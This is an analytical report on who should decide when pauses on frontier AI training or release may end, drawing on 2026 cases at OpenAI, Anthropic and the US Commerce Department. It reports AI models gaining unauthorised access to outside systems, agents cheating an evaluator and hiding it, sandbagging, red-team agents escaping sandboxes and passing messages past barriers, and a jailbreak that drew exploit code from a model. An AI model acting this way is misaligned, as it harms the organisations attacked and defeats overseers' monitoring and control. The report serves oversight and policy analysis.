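# Who should decide when a pause on frontier AI training can end

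## What has to be decided before a pause can end

Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, sometimes stop work on them for safety reasons. A pause stops the training, internal use or release of a model and should end once some condition is met. It can start before or during training, when staff begin to use the model inside the company, or at release to customers. In 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code, work that customers never see.

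Before paused work restarts, a person or body, here called the certifier, must judge that the safety work is sufficient. In 2026 the developers mostly filled this role themselves, though the US Commerce Department filled it for two models already on the market.

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), did not say who would decide when the pause could end. The letter, which had more than 27,000 signatories by May 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts,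 to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was only a minimum, and the letter named no one to judge whether the protocols were good enough or to lift a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, so no one had to make these decisions.

### Four kinds of pause

Who can end a pause depends a good deal on who imposed it. In the simplest case, a developer stops its own work and restarts when it is satisfied. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026 after such a pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

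*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of who controls the pace of AI development, observes that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A company that stops alone may lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on, which would leave the world no safer. The pressure to restart therefore grows each week, regardless of how far the safety work has progressed.

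Developers could instead stop together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers coordinate checkpoints tied to what their models can do. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI systems, the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed him that day. Such checkpoints are a step towards a joint pause, which would remove the penalty for stopping alone but would need a restart rule that binds everyone. Requiring unanimous consent would give a veto to both the most cautious company and the one furthest behind, which has its own reasons to delay the leaders. If companies may leave whenever they like, the pause lasts only until the first one does.

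A state can order a stop and punish those who ignore it. Amodei asked for something like this in November 2026, which Mathur describes as a framework in which regulators could block both commercial release and internal training where they found the risk unacceptable. Such an order would apply only within that state's borders, while a treaty would cover more countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how governments could use controls on computing power to prevent any training run above an agreed threshold. Those governments would also have to agree on conditions for relaxing the limit.

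In general, when a pause covers more rivals, participants are less tempted to restart early because of a rival's progress, but it is harder to get all of them to agree that the pause is over.

### The tasks inside certification

A certifier's yes looks like a single act. It bundles together at least five tasks:

- setting the resumption criteria, the conditions that must hold before paused work may restart;
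- gathering evidence, by testing models, inspecting security and reading the developer's records;
- judging whether the evidence meets the criteria;
- accepting the residual risk, which is whatever risk remains after all safeguards are in place;
- reimposing the pause if the judgement proves wrong.

The decisions needed to end a pause follow the ordinary stages of risk management fairly closely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In their scheme, an organisation uses the planning stage to set an acceptable level of risk, before it has measured anything, and decides whether to accept a particular risk only after analysis. The order matters because a developer that writes its criteria after seeing the test results can set them so that its model just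 passes.

The five tasks could be divided among different bodies. A legislature could write the criteria, a testing laboratory could gather the evidence, a panel of engineers could judge it, a minister could accept the remaining risk, and an inspectorate could have the power to stop work again. There is a decent argument for some such division, because some of the questions are technical and others are about values. Engineers are qualified to judge whether a model can break out of its test environment, but they have no special authority on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm is worth the benefits.

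Dividing the work among several bodies also has a drawback, because a task can be left to nobody. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are already split between different groups, with no structure connecting them. In their account, companies build and decide, while outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be accountable for each consequential decision, so that responsibility for an approval is never spread across a committee.

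Responsibility inside the companies is hardly clearer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies in which twelve developers state how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most of the developers kept discretion over large steps such as pausing, with phrases like "may consider". The researchers could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, which suggests that outsiders cannot tell who would order a pause or end one.

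Reimposing a pause is probably the task that planners neglect most easily, since it arises only after everyone has agreed to move on. It also requires that the steps taken after the pause ended be reversible. A developer can halt a training run or switch off a model that it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour, it has published for anyone to download. A decision to allow publication therefore has to be right the first time. Even where a stop is possible, Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested as a claim and not a fact. A certifier who approves ending a pause on the grounds that it can be reimposed should therefore have rehearsed reimposing it.

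### What counts as enough

Resumption criteria usually take one of three forms: a test threshold, a safety case or a consensus of experts.

With a test threshold, the pause ends when a measurement reaches a number fixed in advance. In the version that Stelling and colleagues use as their standard, developers set one threshold for danger, such as how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and another for control, such as the share of such requests that the safeguards block. If a model crosses the danger threshold, the developer should pause development or deployment until the safeguards meet the control threshold. Test thresholds are attractive because an outsider can check the result.

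But the two numbers mean little unless someone has shown that meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk below a stated tolerance, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. None of the twelve developers scored above 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Several also measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry.

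A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction in British nuclear regulation to 1965. Aviation and other hazardous industries adopted it later. A safety case starts with a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why particular evidence supports each of them. For frontier models, the argument is typically that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Unlike a threshold, a safety case can take into account the developer's design choices, security and staffing. But a reader has to assess it, and competent readers may disagree.

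Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Much of the AI literature concentrates on release, and the case then amounts to saying that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that flight tests without a crash are only one part of the argument. The criticism matters more for a pause on training than for a pause on release, because ending a pause on training requires the certifier to judge a model that does not exist yet. Only its predecessors can be tested, so the case has to rest on how the developer intends to train, monitor and contain the new model.

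They also warn of "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its author had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for frontier AI whom they discuss, would rather have developers put their effort into collecting evidence. They reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, so his objection applies only to bad ones. That seems right, but a certifier still has to tell good cases from bad ones, and the developer knows far more about the system than any reader. The method may also transfer imperfectly to AI even when it is used well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that classical practice relies on clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, while an AI model's behaviour changes with its instructions and with later adjustment.

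Expert consensus is the loosest of the criteria. The pause ends when qualified people broadly agree that it should. This criterion can take account of things that no test measures, but it leaves open who counts as qualified and how much dissent is too much. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risk, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than humans acts as they intend. A rule that required broad agreement among experts might therefore keep a pause in force for years. The three criteria can be combined, since a safety case will cite test results and a panel of experts may review it.

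### What clean tests can establish

Suppose a model fails in some dangerous way with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that n trials in a row pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

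A hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, they need roughly 47,000 in total to support the same claim. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail a hundred times daily.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations in 2026 and at first found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. If each incident appears in only one transcript, a random sample of 30,000 from that pool would miss all three about half the time.

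This assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one real task in a hundred gives the model live passwords, none of the tests do, and the model misuses the passwords every time. The testers would report a bound of 1 in 10,000 when the true failure rate is 1 in 100. More tests of the same sort would lower the bound without correcting the error. Thirty thousand small variations on the same few tasks have a similar problem because they are not really independent trials.

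Test results can't establish how a model will act in use if it behaves differently when tested. If it can recognise a test and acts well whenever it does, then 30,000 clean trials, or even 30 million, measure only its behaviour under observation. Researchers call it sandbagging when a system conceals dangerous capabilities during evaluation, and Stelling and colleagues count this risk among the features that separate frontier AI from older hazardous industries. There is already some evidence of concealment. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a United Nations scientific panel, write that between May and July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Test results can therefore give a certifier good reason to keep a pause in place, but much weaker reason to end one.

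### Whose gains and losses

Two honest certifiers can read the same evidence, agree on the risk, and still reach opposite decisions if they stand to gain different amounts or count different losses. Suppose a certifier gains G if work resumes and counts a loss of L if disaster follows, and the probability of disaster is p. Resuming looks worthwhile to that certifier when G is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below G/L.

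A developer gains 10 from resuming and bears 50 of any loss, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Other people bear the rest. A public body also counts the benefit to customers, which raises the gain to 30, and everyone's losses, which total 3,000. The last column of the table shows the expected result for each decider at a risk of 5%.

| Decider (all figures invented) | Gain counted | Loss counted | Resumes below | Expected result at 5% risk |
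|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 50 | 20% | +7.5 |
| Developer that would lose a further 10 to rivals by waiting | 20 | 50 | 40% | +17.5 |
| Public body | 30 | 3,000 | 1% | −120 |
| Regulator blamed for accidents but not for delay | 0 | 3,000 | never | −150 |

If the risk is between 1% and 20%, the developer resumes training and the public body does not. They can disagree even when both are honest and careful, so better tests will not resolve the disagreement. Competition widens this range because a developer with a rival close behind loses more by waiting. Legal liability would narrow it by making the developer bear more of the loss, but only up to the point of bankruptcy.

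The regulator in the bottom row has the opposite fault. The public knows to blame it if a model it approved causes an accident, but the people who would have benefited from a safe model it refused mostly never find out. An official in that position sees no gain in approving a model, so any risk above zero is too much. Testing cannot help, because 3/n never reaches zero. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sick. They would have reviewers judge the quality of a decision rather than its outcome, so that an official could use the record to defend a well-reasoned approval that turned out badly. That should help in an inquiry, but perhaps less with newspapers and legislators. Requiring the regulator to publish the benefits lost through its refusals, and to decide within a fixed time, would at least give it something to weigh against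 the fear of blame.

### Independence from whom

The usual remedy for a developer's bias is an independent certifier. Rosenbacke and colleagues define an independent checker as one whom the organisation under scrutiny neither pays nor commands, even if the checker works inside its building. It is a sound minimum, but five separate questions bear on how independent a certifier really is:

- **Appointment.** Who chooses the certifier, and can the developer propose or veto names?
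- **Removal.** Who can dismiss it, and must they give a reason? A certifier who serves at someone's pleasure will think about that person before saying no.
- **Funding.** Who pays, and can the payer cut the budget after an unwelcome decision?
- **Access to information.** Can the certifier demand records and run its own tests, or does it see what the developer decides to show?
- **Later employment.** Where do its staff expect to work next? Few people understand frontier models well, and many of the best-paid jobs for them are at the companies under review.

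Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on companies for information, and perhaps later for jobs, can come to see problems as the companies do. An evaluator who sits with a company's engineers every day learns more than a visitor does, but may also find it harder to stop their work.

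A body can be independent of industry without being independent of politicians, and vice versa. An agency with a fixed-term head and funding from a levy on developers is fairly safe from political pressure, but its budget shrinks if the industry does. A government department funded by general taxation doesn't depend on the industry in this way, but a minister can quickly overrule it. Governments also have their own interests in the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments rely on the companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A government that wants a model for its own agencies, or fears that a rival country will get ahead, may press for an early restart as hard as any shareholder. After a public accident, the same government may forbid a restart that the evidence supports.

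Completely insulating the decision from politics would not obviously improve it. Whoever accepts the residual risk accepts it for everyone it might harm, and a body that elected officials cannot question or replace has a poor claim to do that. The case for insulating the people who gather and judge the evidence is much stronger, because a model's failure rate does not depend on who is in office.

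## OpenAI and Anthropic judging their own pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its newest models in 2026, and each time it decided when to start again without needing an outsider's agreement. Anthropic has put off training its next model and will decide when to begin in the same way.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL), while Anthropic delayed pretraining, which comes before RL. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. In RL, the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and the training process rewards successful attempts. Because the model is already acting during RL, it can do damage before anyone releases it.

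### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities.

Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower level, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy also committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI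 had therefore specified in advance when it would stop, but it had been much vaguer about when it could restart. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company would judge what was sufficient.

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It used the time to attack its own research systems and extend its monitoring. It began moving code written by models into stronger sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. It also cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that an intruder could exploit.

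The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI wants an alert to reach staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

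This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a run to continue. OpenAI published nothing as definite about restarting a run. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale, checked the safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". In its August post, OpenAI gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough and named no result that would keep the run on hold. It restarted the run ten days later, on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

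OpenAI ended the rest of the pause one research workload at a time. Staff moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. This let the company restart the safest work early, but it also required many small approvals, and OpenAI did not say who gave them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the changes to reporters and at the same briefing described the pressure to end the pause. He spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

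### The September pause

On 20 September, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools.

Reports give different dates for the incident. NDTV carried an agency story that put it on 2 September. But The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own report, also dates the incident to 20 September. NDTV's "2" is probably a typo for "20".

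OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). This criterion is very weak because outsiders cannot tell when a company has become confident or whether that confidence is justified.

The work itself was more substantial. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune reports that the agents got out of their sandboxes, spread from one system to another and connected to the live internet, by exploiting badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also managed to exchange messages despite barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

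OpenAI said the exercise had found no easy route to the internet that its monitors would have missed. This does not rule out a route that is hard to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. The case for restarting therefore depended a good deal on the monitors working and on staff responding in time.

The Straits Times reported that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Anyone who thought the repairs inadequate could object only after three weeks of further training.

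One day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, had published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One researcher from each had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

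Even with that access, the review could not support either restart. It covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

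### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had already paused some work in the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company stopped running its riskier RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. By 1 September it had resumed most of its RL, again on its own judgement, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

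On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pretraining would move from November to January. He said that no incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He argued that AI developers had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and should slow down.

Anthropic used the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Mathur reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began to replace outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

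A certifier needs to know how many flaws remain, which a count of eighteen thousand repairs doesn't show. A standard way to estimate this is to have two teams search the same system independently and compare their lists. Suppose teams A and B each find 20 flaws, and 4 appear on both lists. Team B found a fifth of A's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total at 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100. The teams found 36 between them, so about 64 remain. The true number is likely to be higher if some flaws are harder to find than others. A developer could publish an estimate like this, with a limit set beforehand, to give outsiders a better basis for judgment than a tally of repairs.

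UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if the work has not produced proper results by January, but does not define proper results. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the delay and his company's other voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. These measures include a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he would like legislators to adopt a longer version of this rule.

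Anthropic's delay also has a different default from OpenAI's August hold. OpenAI's largest run was to stay on hold until staff had gathered more evidence. Anthropic plans to start training its next model on a set date, and will do so unless it decides otherwise. The difference hardly matters if the evidence is clear, but if it is ambiguous, which seems more likely here, the default may well determine whether training goes ahead.

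Amodei believes AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this position holds only if well-run operations and moderate caution are enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is woefully inadequate for what comes next. Their disagreement affects what could justify ending the delay. Better security is the right evidence if the main danger is that someone steals the weights. But if the main danger is that nobody yet knows how to align a far more capable model, Anthropic could finish every repair on its list and still have no good reason to start.

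### The committees inside the companies

OpenAI has two internal bodies that might be expected to judge a restart, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the group evaluates models and reports to the committee and the company's leadership. By that description, the group advises on decisions that others make.

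The committee has more power, though it was not independent at first. Its first leaders included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. Altman was thus helping to lead a body meant to scrutinise his own company's decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that OpenAI later turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board with authority to delay model launches over safety concerns.

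OpenAI paused training, not launches, in August and September. A committee that can hold back a product does not clearly have the right to keep a training run paused. Its members could presumably push for that as directors, but the August post does not mention any approval by the committee or the advisory group, and the October reports do not identify who approved the restart they describe.

At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors. Even the directors it selects owe duties to the stockholders, according to an article quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. They probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Anthropic has since gained more stockholders. KTVU reports that the company listed its shares on 19 November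 2026 and raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later.

Anthropic's written policy gives these bodies little to enforce. The version adopted in 2026 promises a delay if the company's leaders both believe Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and are sufficiently worried about catastrophe, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the policy now contains only statements of intent and that readers must decide whether to trust Anthropic's leadership. A board can hold managers to a rule much more easily than to an intention that depends on their own assessment of the race.

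### What OpenAI thinks should be enough

OpenAI has said more about future standards than about those it used in August and September. On 6 September Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company would withhold further scaling on its own as needed. That month OpenAI also took up safety cases for training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. In November Pachocki called for shared standards for red-teaming these cases, in which people look for holes in the argument, before anyone first uses a model. Red-teaming would help against the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues fear, provided the developer does not pick only friendly red-teamers.

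Pachocki's main proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, was that developers commit to stopping at the same agreed level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He wanted to base the level partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

The calculation is short. At each token, the model has assigned some probability p to the token that actually came next. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over N tokens and reverse the sign:

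L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

L is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and the perplexity is e^L. A model that always had two equally likely tokens to choose from would have a perplexity of 2. Lower scores mean better predictions. The table uses OpenAI's published scores as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them. The middle columns assume natural logarithms, and the probability is a geometric average.

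| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% | New abilities, of a kind not yet known |

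Only ten percentage points separate the original ChatGPT from a model that answers open mathematical questions. Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to foresee which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever comes next. This is the best argument for his measure, because a capability test works only if someone has thought of the capability, whereas a developer can track perplexity throughout pretraining and stop at a set value. He also expects that AI could help produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve.

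Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admitted. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses progress made outside pretraining, most notably through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence.

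Perplexity's most damaging flaw seems to be that it misses progress made outside pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to focus on the later stages of training, which the score does not capture.

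The figures are also difficult to check. OpenAI measured them on held-out parts of its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so outsiders cannot repeat the test without the company's help. A shared dataset would solve this if developers could agree on one and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and The Vanguard USA found no reports of other developers agreeing.

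Perplexity would determine when to stop. In a November statement published by OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed monitorability as the first criterion for resuming. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing, and whether it is misbehaving, from signs such as its chain of thought. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

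Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a way to score monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, their tests compare how easy different models are to monitor and check whether a stronger monitor extracts more from the same reasoning. The score therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a developer could pass by building a better monitor.

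Guan and colleagues warn that changes in training methods, data or scale could weaken monitorability. Fortune reports that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Pachocki said that OpenAI designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in that reasoning, but he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He therefore suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as the milestone. Nobody has built one yet, so a developer that paused until one existed would not know how long the pause would last.

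Altman and Brockman accept that applying any shared standard will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". They say society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They do not say who should decide whether a particular developer has met the standard.

### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pause happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the plan and the delay, and the company alone decides when the work is finished. The same complaint applies to OpenAI, whose own statements supply the dates its training stopped and restarted.

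One reply is that pauses hurt the companies too much to be a pretence. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches is unconvinced because Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. That rise is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

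Even if the pause did set the company back, that would be decent evidence that training had stopped, but not that the safety work was sufficient when training resumed. If anything, a company that loses ground each week has a stronger motive to decide early that the work is sufficient.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, is better evidence. In it, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Because companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But securities law protects investors, who need to know that a delay might reduce revenue, not what test the model must pass in January. The passages that Tech Trenches quotes do not mention a test.

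The remaining argument for letting companies judge their own pauses is speed. OpenAI's monitoring rule requires staff to halt a suspicious run within about an hour of its detection, and no outside body could match that. But speed matters much more for stopping than for restarting. OpenAI restarted on 1 October and explained itself on 23 October. If it had explained itself on 1 October and restarted on 23 October, outsiders would have had three weeks to examine its claims, but OpenAI would have lost three weeks of training. It would have found that loss hard to accept alone because, as Altman and Brockman complain, it does not know whether its rivals keep to comparable standards.

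## The US Commerce Department and the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, and 18 days later it let both return. The order applied to the release of finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. The case still bears on who should end a training pause, because the government, rather than the developer, decided when the suspension could end.

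### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public model of this class. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release, according to the Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign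 military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's, which is that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

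At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), the company would need an individual licence "until further notice" before it gave any foreign national access to either model, or face criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company disabled both models for every user that evening.

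Technical staff from Anthropic met officials almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, negotiated with Lutnick in person, while Dario Amodei kept mostly out of the talks to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, about 100 according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the department knew who would be using it, so vetting the users partly substituted for the classifiers used with Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order completely, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

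### How a rule about foreigners took the models offline for everyone

Lutnick used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule would normally require.

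The same law covers some transfers inside the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The June order therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as to a user in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone's access.

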